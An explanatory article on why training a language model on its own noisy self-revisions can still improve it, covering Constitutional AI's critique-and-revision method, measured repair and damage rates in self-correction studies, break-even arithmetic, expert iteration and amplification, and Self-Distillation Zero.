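# Why noisy self-revisions can still improve a model when used as training data

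## How a model's own revisions become training data

Training on self-revisions is a way to improve a language model using text that a language model wrote. A model answers a prompt, looks over this draft and writes a new version, called the revision. Developers then use the revisions as examples for further training. The model that rewrites the draft is called the reviser. The trained model, which learns from the revisions, may be the same model as the reviser or a different one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made the method widely known with *Constitutional AI*, in which they used it at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers.

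The appeal is that revisions cost little and people need not write them. The trouble is that many of them are bad.

### Probabilities, examples and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To produce an answer, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same prompt can produce both good and poor answers.

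A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Bai and colleagues sampled at T = 1, so their drafts and revisions were drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities and included some unlucky draws.

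Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example answers. For each example, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to the answer after its prompt, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to raise that probability. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over the examples. This formula does not depend on whether an answer is good, so training pushes up the probability of wrong examples as well as right ones. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers lose the probability that the examples gain. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt changes its answers to similar prompts that were never in the training set.

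Fine-tuning thus contains no measure of quality, and developers who want one often use a preference model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, which gives a preference pair, and training adjusts the preference model until the marked answers tend to score higher. In the standard version, the first answer's score minus the second's determines the probability that a person would prefer the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. Developers can then train an assistant to write answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference model makes errors, and Bai and colleagues advise particular caution with high scores, which match human preferences less closely.

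### From draft to training example

The model that revised its own answers in *Constitutional AI* had been trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, so it was willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers gave it prompts designed to provoke such help. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In its first draft, the model cheerfully agrees and recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

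The researchers then add a fixed instruction to the conversation, asking for specific ways the last answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous, illegal and so on. The model generates a critique describing hacking into someone else's wifi as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. The researchers add a second fixed instruction to rewrite the answer without any such content. In the revision, the assistant calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

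After the user's question, the conversation contains a draft, a request for a critique, the critique, a request for a revision, and the revision. The training example keeps only the question and the revision, as if the assistant had given the revision as its first answer. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to give the revised answer right away. The critique affects training only through the revision, which is fortunate because Bai and colleagues found many critiques inaccurate or overstated.

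A revised answer has the same form as a draft, so the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, each guided by one of 16 written principles about harm, drawn at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had so far learned only to predict text, on the revisions from all four rounds, whether or not each one improved on its draft. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

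### Self-correction at inference

In self-correction at inference, a model drafts, reviews and rewrites an answer for a user, but isn't trained on the rewrite. Researchers have measured the quality of revisions most closely in this setting, because on a test with known answers they can check each answer before and after revision. The repair rate is the share of bad drafts that revision turns into good answers, and the damage rate is the share of good drafts that it turns into bad ones.

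The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Earlier papers had reported large gains on reasoning tests, but some of them had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so correct drafts were never revised. Huang and colleagues tested models with and without the answer key. With it, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Some of the gain on multiple choice would occur even if the model were guessing, since the key rules out wrong options one after another. Without the key, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after a second.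 GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. The answers it changed more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, accuracy fell by 37.7 points, so at least 37.7% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, which is about half of the answers that had been right. Huang and colleagues think revision failed because the models could not tell which of their answers were correct. They suspect that on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant, the request for a review itself nudged the model towards another option.

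The smaller drops are less certain because every model except GPT-3.5 answered a sample of only 200 questions per test. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's drop from 91.5% to 90.0% amounts to three. Meta's Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Huang and colleagues also limited their claim to reasoning. They accepted that self-correction can help with style and safety, which is what Bai and colleagues had used it for.

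A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no study that reliably showed self-correction working on general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting the model. They allowed an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break down into parts. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and after large-scale fine-tuning for the purpose. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback. They also objected that some positive results started from needlessly weak drafts. If the first prompt leaves out information that the revision prompt contains, revision will look effective regardless of how well the model can find its own errors.

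Where does this stand now? The 2026 evidence is more mixed than the title of the 2023 paper would suggest. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with downloadable parameters on GSM8K, on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and on questions about inferring causes from correlations (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a little under half of the total. Some of the gains were large. The counts for five of the models, turned into rates, look like this:

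| Model | Test | Right before revision | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |

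The two Llama models repair wrong answers at the same rate, and Llama-3.1-8B spoils right answers more than three times as often as Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the 8B model gains 25.5 points and the 70B model loses 1.1, because they start from very different accuracies. The 70B model had 2,921 right answers to spoil and only 349 wrong ones to repair, while the 8B model had 230 right and 1,089 wrong. The settings differed between runs, so comparisons across rows are rough. The 8B model's starting accuracy of 17.4% is also far below its usual score on GSM8K, so the complaint about weak drafts probably applies to part of its gain.

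The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same BoolQ drafts, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral wording lowered it least, while wordings that pressed the model to switch its answer increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a materials-science test, included five models that do not reason at length before answering. Across these models, revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, for a net loss of 2.1%. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was a false critique, in which the model identified an error that did not exist and changed the answer to correct it. Revision did more harm on easy questions than on hard ones, as one would expect if most of the easy drafts were already right.

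The more favourable results come from tasks where checking is easier than solving. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from 11.0% to 13.5%. There it changed 11.0% of all answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Since only 11.0% had been right at first, revision overturned about three quarters of its right answers. The model seems to have been guessing again at questions beyond its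 ability rather than correcting mistakes.

Stronger models are not clearly better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and hypothesizes that strong models make deeper mistakes. Zhang's figures do not fit this pattern neatly, since the model with the highest repair rate in the table was already right on four problems in five. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models gained 4.4% on average when given hints they had written themselves, even though many of the hints were too general, illogical or empty.

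Models may fail to correct some errors partly because the errors appear to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own turn. A model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but it may stop without correcting the same answer in its own turn. The paper defines a model's blind spot as one minus the ratio of its accuracy after errors in its own turn to its accuracy after the same errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but 28 of the same 100 in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

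These models could correct the planted errors but did not do so unprompted. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data, which for ordinary assistants contain almost no examples of someone noticing a mistake and backtracking. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced it by 76.0%. Still, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery from planted errors in every model tested, including models without special training for it.

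The blind spot explains less about self-revision than its size suggests. In Tsui's main test nobody asks the model to look for faults, whereas the wifi procedure includes that request, which may have some of the same effect as "Wait". Planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed on their own, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may be unable to recognise the rest at all.

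A revision is likely to improve on the draft when the task is easy to check. On other tasks the chance is about even or worse, and the revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yet when Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on revisions of this kind, many of them based on faulty critiques, it was less harmful than the assistant that had written them. This raises the question of why revisions too unreliable to give to a user can still be worth training on.

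## The claim that revisions need only be better on average

The usual explanation is that a model fine-tuned on thousands of revisions learns what they tend to look like, so it should end up about as good as they are on average. If the average revision is better than the average draft, the trained model should be better than the model that wrote the drafts, even if many of the revisions were worse than the drafts they replaced.

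### The derivation

Take a prompt x, its draft d and its revision r, and let q(x, y) be a score for the quality of an answer y. E[…] stands for the average over the prompts and over the randomness of sampling. Suppose that the trained model gives each possible answer to x with the same probability as the reviser does. Then:

expected quality of the trained model = E[q(x, r)]

E[q(x, r)] = E[q(x, d)] + E[q(x, r) − q(x, d)]

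The top line is the assumption about copying. The bottom line adds and subtracts the mean quality of the drafts, so it holds for any set of drafts and revisions. Its last term is the average gain.

How much the gain varies between revisions does not matter. If three revisions in five add 10 points and the other two lose 5, the average gain is 4 points, and the trained model should be 4 points better than the drafts. Users who received the revisions directly would also get answers 4 points better on average. The derivation alone therefore does not show that training has an advantage over self-correction at inference.

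The assumption about copying has some basis in how fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning minimizes the sum of −log p(answer | prompt), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 81 of 100 revisions for one prompt refuse a request and 19 comply, the best-fitting model refuses with probability 0.81. In practice, the match is approximate because a training set has only a few revisions per prompt and the model has to generalize from similar prompts.

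Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, derive a version that allows for imperfect copying. They study a model that scores its own answers and trains on the high scorers, rather than one that rewrites its answers, but the structure is the same:

improvement from training ≥ gap − copying error

The gap is the mean quality of the selected answers minus the mean quality of all the answers. The copying error is the most that the new model's quality can differ from that of the selected answers. If selection raises mean quality by 5 points and the copying error is at most 2, training improves the model by at least 3. If the gap is zero or negative, training is not guaranteed to improve the model. Song and colleagues found such gaps on maths problems for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, with nearly every scoring method they tried.

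The argument for training on revisions uses four premises:

1. The average gain is positive on the prompts used.
2. The trained model reproduces the average quality of the revisions it learns from.
3. The gain carries over to new prompts.
4. Quality adds up, so good revisions can offset bad ones.

Developers can estimate the average gain by scoring a sample of drafts and revisions, if they have a score they trust. Copying is harder to check. Song and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can outscore its training data, for example by learning the answer format that a test expects. A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the revisions were better than the drafts. The model also copies the reviser's mistakes, and consistent mistakes do not average out.

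An experiment on arithmetic problems shows how a gain can fail to carry over to a different mix of problems. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had one model solve problems again after reading another model's worked solution. This isn't self-revision, but it also has a repair rate and a damage rate. Reitich measured both rates on two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. When every set had the same mix of simple and deeply nested problems, the predictions were off by 0.8 points on average. When the third set contained only one level of nesting, they were off by 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each level roughly halved that error. So a developer who measures the gain on one mix of prompts can't assume the same gain on another, even before considering what the trained model has learned.

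### The arithmetic of repair and damage

Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and a reviser repairs 60% of bad drafts and spoils 5% of good ones. Of 1,000 prompts, 400 have bad drafts. Revision repairs 240 of them and spoils 30 of the 600 good drafts, which leaves 190 bad answers. The share of bad answers falls from 40% to 19%, an average gain of 21 points.

If the same reviser gets 1,000 prompts with only 20 bad drafts, it repairs 12 of them and spoils 49 of the 980 good ones, so bad answers rise from 2% to 5.7%. The reviser is no worse than before, but it now spoils more drafts than it repairs because so few were bad to begin with.

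If b is the share of bad drafts, then

average gain = b × repair rate − (1 − b) × damage rate

The gain is zero when the two terms are equal, and solving for b gives

break-even share of bad drafts = damage rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

This reviser breaks even when 7.7% of the drafts are bad (0.05 / 0.65). Revision raises average quality when more are bad and lowers it when fewer are.

| Bad drafts per 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Bad answers after revision |
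|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 540 | 5 | 365 |
| 400 | 240 | 30 | 190 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the same accounting but calls the repair rate the critique score and one minus the damage rate the confidence level. Reitich also uses it to calculate how high the repair rate must be for revision to break even. It must be 3 times the damage rate when 75% of drafts are good, and 19 times when 95% are good. At 95%, a damage rate above 5.3% rules out any gain, because the repair rate cannot exceed 100%.

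GPT-4 was close to this limit when Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K. Only 9 of its 200 first answers were wrong, but 17 were wrong after one round of revision. Reitich calculates from these totals that revision made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, depending on how many of the nine it corrected. Even if it had corrected all nine, accuracy would have fallen if it had also made 10 of the other 191 answers wrong.

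In Zhang's test of Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the break-even share comes to about 13.5%, just above the 10.7% of drafts that were wrong. In the test of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it is about 35%, far below the 82.6% of drafts that were wrong.

The rates in the worked example are slightly generous. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised answers from three difficult question sets. It repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones with one revision method, and repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5% with another. The break-even shares are therefore 15.5% and 8.7%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if a reviser kept the same rates through many revisions of the same answers, the share of bad answers would settle at the break-even share, whatever it was at the start.

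Revisions are more likely to improve answers on average when the prompts were chosen to provoke bad ones, because there are few good drafts to spoil. Bai and colleagues took many of their prompts from crowdworkers who had been asked to bait a model into harmful replies, and had a model write similar ones. They also mixed in ordinary helpful answers but sensibly left these unrevised, since they had less harm to remove. The gain on the provocative prompts is therefore a poor guide to what the same reviser would do to everyday answers.

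Picking harder prompts does not always help, since the repair and damage rates may change too. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each GSM8K problem and another model, Qwen 2.5, chose between them. On problems of one to three sentences, 77.7% of the first answers were right, and letting Qwen choose raised accuracy by 2.6 points. On problems of six sentences or more, only 53.7% were right, so a larger share needed repair, yet accuracy fell by 2.2 points. The estimated repair rate was 14% on the short problems and 4% on the long ones, while the damage rate rose from 0.7% to 7.5%. The fall in accuracy was only three problems out of 134, and Reitich chose sentence count after trying six features, so I would treat this only as an illustration.

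All these calculations treat one repaired answer as cancelling one spoiled answer. Zhang's formula can weight damage relative to repair, but the experiments only use a weight of 1. In the example with 400 bad drafts, the reviser repairs eight answers for each one it spoils, so revision is worthwhile only if a spoiled answer does less than eight times as much harm as a repaired one does good. That is easy to accept for school maths, but much harder to accept if the spoiled answer gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

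### Better than what?

So far "better" has meant better than the draft. A developer deciding whether to train on revisions also needs to compare them with the current output of the model to be trained, and with the best other data available at the same cost.

When a model trains on revisions of its own drafts, the drafts and its current output are usually the same thing. They differ if the drafting prompt handicaps the model, which was Kamoi and colleagues' complaint about needlessly weak drafts. They also differ if one model writes the revisions and another learns from them. Under the four premises, the change in the trained model is

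mean quality of the drafts + average gain − current quality of the model

Suppose the reviser from the worked example writes training data for a newer model that already answers 85% of the prompts well. Revision raises the share of good answers from 60% in the drafts to 81%, but the newer model would get worse if it copied the revisions faithfully, falling from 85% to 81%.

Revisions may also be an inefficient use of compute. Each one requires the model to write a draft, a critique and the revision itself. With about the same compute, the model could write three drafts, and if the task has an automatic test, as many programming tasks do, the developer could keep a draft that passes. If each draft had an independent 60% chance of being good, at least one of the three would be good for 93.6% of prompts. Drafts for the same prompt tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but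 it could easily be above the revisions' 81%. The drafts that pass would then be better training data than the revisions, even though the revisions are better than the drafts on average.

The results in *Constitutional AI* also depend on which model is used for comparison. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful model that wrote the drafts, and more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained model it started from. It was still more harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF on human judgements of both harm and helpfulness. That last comparison is uneven because the RLHF assistant needed those human judgements and was trained by a different method.

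### Expert iteration and iterated amplification

Training a model on improved versions of its own output predates language-model assistants. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. A slower search program, the expert, uses these proposals to guide 10,000 simulations per move and usually finds a better move. The network then learns to pick the expert's moves without searching. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

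Here the search, or expert, is the reviser, and the network, or apprentice, is the trained model. According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the network improves depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, which caps the possible gain, and on how close the new apprentice comes to the expert's level. These are again the average gain and the copying error. The gain must also carry over to positions the search never examined, because the network meets such positions in real games.

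Anthony and colleagues' results suggest that a model can match the quality of its examples without reproducing each choice. After training on 100,000 of the search's moves, the network still failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time. After 300,000 more moves, it played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Some wrong predictions weaken play more than others. They also compared a network that learned only the search's final choice with one that learned how often the search had tried each move. The two networks predicted moves about equally well, but the second was stronger by 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games. Its training penalised confusing two similar moves less than making a serious blunder.

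Hex has an outside check that self-revision usually lacks. Every simulated game ends in a win or a loss under the rules, which gives the search real information about which moves are better. Winning is also the only aim, so a player that wins more often is better by definition. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used a version of the same method, also tested directly for improvement by replacing its expert only when the new one had beaten the old. Anthony and colleagues skipped such tests because they required too much computation, and found them unnecessary for Hex.

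*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) proposed doing something similar for tasks that have no score. Amplification means calling a model many times to get a better answer than one call would give, for example by splitting a question into parts. Distillation means training the model to give the better answer directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person breaks up the question, copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines the results. The paper comes very close to the claim about averages when it says that the collaboration "just needs to help at all". If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their combined answer.

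Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. The program split a request for 20 repetitions into two requests for 10 and fed the result of the first into the second. The model learned such tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it remained less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. Because the program split each task correctly by design, the experiments support the distillation step only when the improvement step is sound. They did not test an improver that misjudges the work, as a reviser often does.

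The assumption that good answers offset bad ones is also less safe for amplification than for revision. If an answer combines ten parts, each wrong 1% of the time, and any wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, the answer is wrong nearly 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this, with the combined answers to harder questions slightly less accurate than the model's answers to the easier questions they were built from. A revision draws on one draft and perhaps one critique, so it has fewer inputs whose errors could make it wrong.

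Self-revision relies on the same three premises as both older methods: the improved answers are better on average, the model learns to copy them faithfully, and the improvement carries over to new cases. Like amplification, it has no final score to settle which answer is better. But in amplification, a person or a program known to be correct decides how to build the improved answer. In *Constitutional AI*, people wrote the principles and a few worked examples, and the model decided what was wrong with each draft and how to change it.

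## Why training can gain where a single revision at inference does not

Training on revisions can help even when showing them to users does not, because the two uses seldom involve the same revisions. A developer has far more control over a training set than over the questions that users send. If the revisions were the same, training would have no advantage, since a developer could show users any revisions that were better than drafts on average, and a model that copied revisions that were no better should not improve.

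### What a developer can do with training data

A developer can choose training prompts that tend to produce bad drafts, whereas users choose the prompts at inference, and a good model already answers most of those well. The reviser from the earlier example made answers worse when 2% of the drafts were bad, but more than halved the share of bad answers when 40% were. A model trained on revisions of the weaker drafts may also improve on similar prompts, without anyone running the reviser on everyday ones. A developer could get some of this benefit at inference by revising only the answers to risky prompts, but would have to recognise those prompts as they arrive.

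A developer can also discard training examples, while a user expects an answer to every question. In the example with 400 bad drafts, 810 of the 1,000 revisions are good. A perfect check would keep those and drop the other 190, so the model would learn only from good answers. Such a check is realistic for training questions with known answers. Using an answer key makes results on self-correction at inference misleading, because no key exists there, but using one to build a training set is fair. The check also removes questions the reviser gets wrong, so the remaining set is easier than the original.

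Revision at inference takes extra compute for every answer, whereas training only requires generating the revisions once. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) makes the same argument for having a model sample several answers, check them and train on those that pass. Training can therefore use less compute overall, but that doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

Training might also produce a model better than its reviser, because scattered errors in thousands of revisions can partly cancel out, while a user gets a single revision with whatever errors it contains. A trained model did overtake its reviser in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems, and the reviser was the same model given the error messages from the attempt and, if another attempt had passed the tests, that solution. The training program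 compared the probabilities that the model and the reviser gave to each token of the attempt and moved the model's probabilities towards the reviser's, without having the reviser write new answers.

Before training, the model solved 27.9% of the problems alone and the informed reviser solved 42.5%. After training, the model solved 48.3% without seeing any feedback. In another run the reviser stayed frozen and the model still reached 48.8%, so improvement in the reviser can't account for the whole difference. Smoothing is one possible explanation. Another is that over many training steps the model received test results on many new attempts, far more information than the reviser had for any single answer.

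When Hübotter and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the reviser's answers that passed the tests, it solved 42.7%, almost exactly the reviser's level. The same fine-tuning lowered its average on four measures of other abilities from 43.5 to 41.4. The model appears to have trained on the same 131 problems used in the final test, with half of the unit tests held back, so these figures don't show how well the gain carries over to new problems.

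### When the average gain is zero

None of this helps if the developer trains on every revision and the average gain on the chosen prompts is zero or negative, because a model that copies such data faithfully ends up no better than its drafts. If training can smooth out errors in revisions, it can presumably do the same for errors in drafts, so smoothing is not a reason to revise the drafts first.

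A model's accuracy often barely changes when it revises without help. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models and a group of human annotators the same instructions for answering and then revising. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. For four of the five, revising was statistically no different from answering again from scratch. The humans' accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%.

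In a second task, they had to guess a film reviewer's score out of ten from the text of the review. Revision made all five models worse. The mean squared error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst affected, rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while the humans' error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. A developer who fine-tuned a model on those revised scores without filtering them would teach it to guess less accurately. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer GPT-5.2.

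They explain the failures by arguing that a model that sees only its own earlier answer gains no information, and so cannot become less uncertain about the right answer. This is too strong as a general rule. Models did improve without outside help on the SAT problems that Stav and colleagues used, because the formula contains everything needed to check an answer. The argument is a better fit for tasks like the film scores, where a model rereading its draft has nothing to check it against.

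### Self-Distillation Zero

One recent result looks like a counterexample, because a model that barely improved when it revised its answers improved substantially after training on its revisions. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to revise its answers to AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition. It solved 59.6% of the problems at the first attempt and 60.7% after revision. They then fine-tuned it on 6,000 of its successful revisions, separately for maths and for programming. Its average score over eight benchmarks in the two subjects rose from 49.8% to 57.6%.

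The model, however, had help with its revisions. For each subject, He and colleagues had it write one draft answer to each of 10,000 questions, then checked the drafts automatically. About half were right. After each wrong draft, they inserted a sentence stating that the response was incorrect and that the model would start over. After each right one, they inserted a sentence announcing a rephrasing. The model then wrote three new versions of each answer, 30,000 in all. The training set included 6,000 of these, all with the right answer. In the AIME24 test, the model was also told whether each draft was right, but it gained only 1.1 points.

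The gains of 1.1 and 7.8 points therefore come from very different sets of revisions. The AIME24 figure counts every revision, good or bad. In the training data, revisions that were all correct replaced drafts of which about half were correct.

Part of the improvement comes from checking the answers rather than revising them. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only its correct first attempts, the average reached 54.3%. Checked first attempts therefore account for 4.5 points of the 7.8-point gain, and revision for perhaps the other 3.3. For a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the average rose from 41.1% to 46.7% with checked first attempts and to 50.3% with checked revisions. The split between checking and revision is rough because the two kinds of training data also differ in form.

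Unlike Bai and colleagues, He and colleagues kept the draft in the training example, and they used each example in two ways. In one, the model sees the question, the draft and the inserted sentence, and learns to write the revision. In the other, it sees only the question and learns to write the draft, the inserted sentence and the revision as one answer. The fine-tuned model so learned to stop and start again in the middle of an answer, and its answers became much longer.

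A second phase shortened them. The model wrote one answer to each of 9,000 further questions. The fine-tuned reviser was told whether each answer was right and gave its own probabilities for every token in it. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the reviser's.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average, eight benchmarks | AIME24, first answer | AIME24, after revision | Tokens in first answer | Tokens in revision |
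|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 3,708 | 5,098 |
| After fine-tuning on revisions | 57.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 8,458 | 8,137 |
| After both phases | 60.3% | 68.3% | 73.6% | 3,518 | 3,314 |

After the first phase of training, one answer from the fine-tuned model was nearly as long as a draft and a revision from the original model combined, though it was correct more often (66.7% against 60.7%). After the second phase, a single answer took 3,518 tokens, compared with 8,806 for drafting and revising. He and colleagues estimate that the model wrote at most 224.5 million tokens of training text. The shorter answers would save that many tokens after roughly 42,000 questions, not counting the computation for training itself.

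One of their control runs tests the objection from inference more directly. They skipped the fine-tuning on successful revisions and ran only the second phase, with the untrained model as reviser. The reviser was still told whether each answer was right, but nothing filtered out its bad advice. The average over the eight benchmarks rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%, and accuracy on AIME24 from 59.6% to 61.2%. The same reviser gained 1.1 points when used at inference and 1.6 points as a source of training data, which is about what the argument from averages predicts.

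The small differences here are unreliable. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of related methods, note that an AIME test has only thirty questions, so one more right answer adds over three points, and that scores can differ by up to fifteen points between runs. He and colleagues sampled repeatedly, which reduces sampling noise but does not make the thirty questions more representative. Robert and Qader also warn that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models, but researchers have not found this effect on Olmo models. The 9.2-point gain on Olmo-3 therefore makes the main result harder to dismiss.

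Across the six maths benchmarks, the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 66.7% to 70.4% after the first phase and to 72.5% after the second. Training can raise a model's average score while narrowing the range of solutions it finds, but that narrowing would have lowered this share.

He et al. tested only models that answer without reasoning at length first. When they trained Qwen3-4B with such reasoning switched on, using a related method that shows the reviser a full solution, its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 73.5% to 63.7%. Robert and Qader report relative losses of up to 17% for reasoning models in similar experiments. Their explanation is that a reviser that has seen the solution doesn't need to hesitate or backtrack, so the training removes habits the model needs when it isn't given the solution.

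### What happens without the filter

He and colleagues also compared filtered with unfiltered revisions in a smaller experiment on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They fine-tuned another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different sets of answers, each covering about the same number of puzzles. The scores are the share of new puzzles solved in one attempt and the share solved in at least one of four attempts.

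| Training data | Examples | Solved in one attempt | Solved in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.410 | 0.639 |
| Revisions, unfiltered | 6,500 | 0.529 | 0.717 |
| First attempts, right ones only | 6,200 | 0.552 | 0.768 |
| Revisions, right ones only | 5,900 | 0.630 | 0.810 |

Training on unfiltered revisions raised accuracy by 11.9 points compared with no training. He et al. conclude that noisy revisions actively hurt, but this is true only in comparison with filtered data. The unfiltered revisions did worse than filtered first attempts by 2.3 points and worse than filtered revisions by 10.1. A developer who cannot check answers cannot filter the data, so the comparison with the untrained model matters most to them.

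The 11.9-point gain does not prove that noisy revisions help, because the experiment does not include a model fine-tuned on unfiltered first attempts. Fine-tuning on almost any set of Countdown answers might teach the model the expected format or teach it to follow the puzzle's rules. Revising would account for the whole gain if training on unfiltered first attempts left the model at 0.41, and for none of it if that training also gave about 0.53.

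Comparing the two filtered rows gives better evidence for revision. Both sets contain only correct answers from the same model, and training on the revisions gave a score 7.8 points higher. He and colleagues think this isolates the value of the revision step. It nearly does, but the model may solve different puzzles when revising than on its first attempt, so the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

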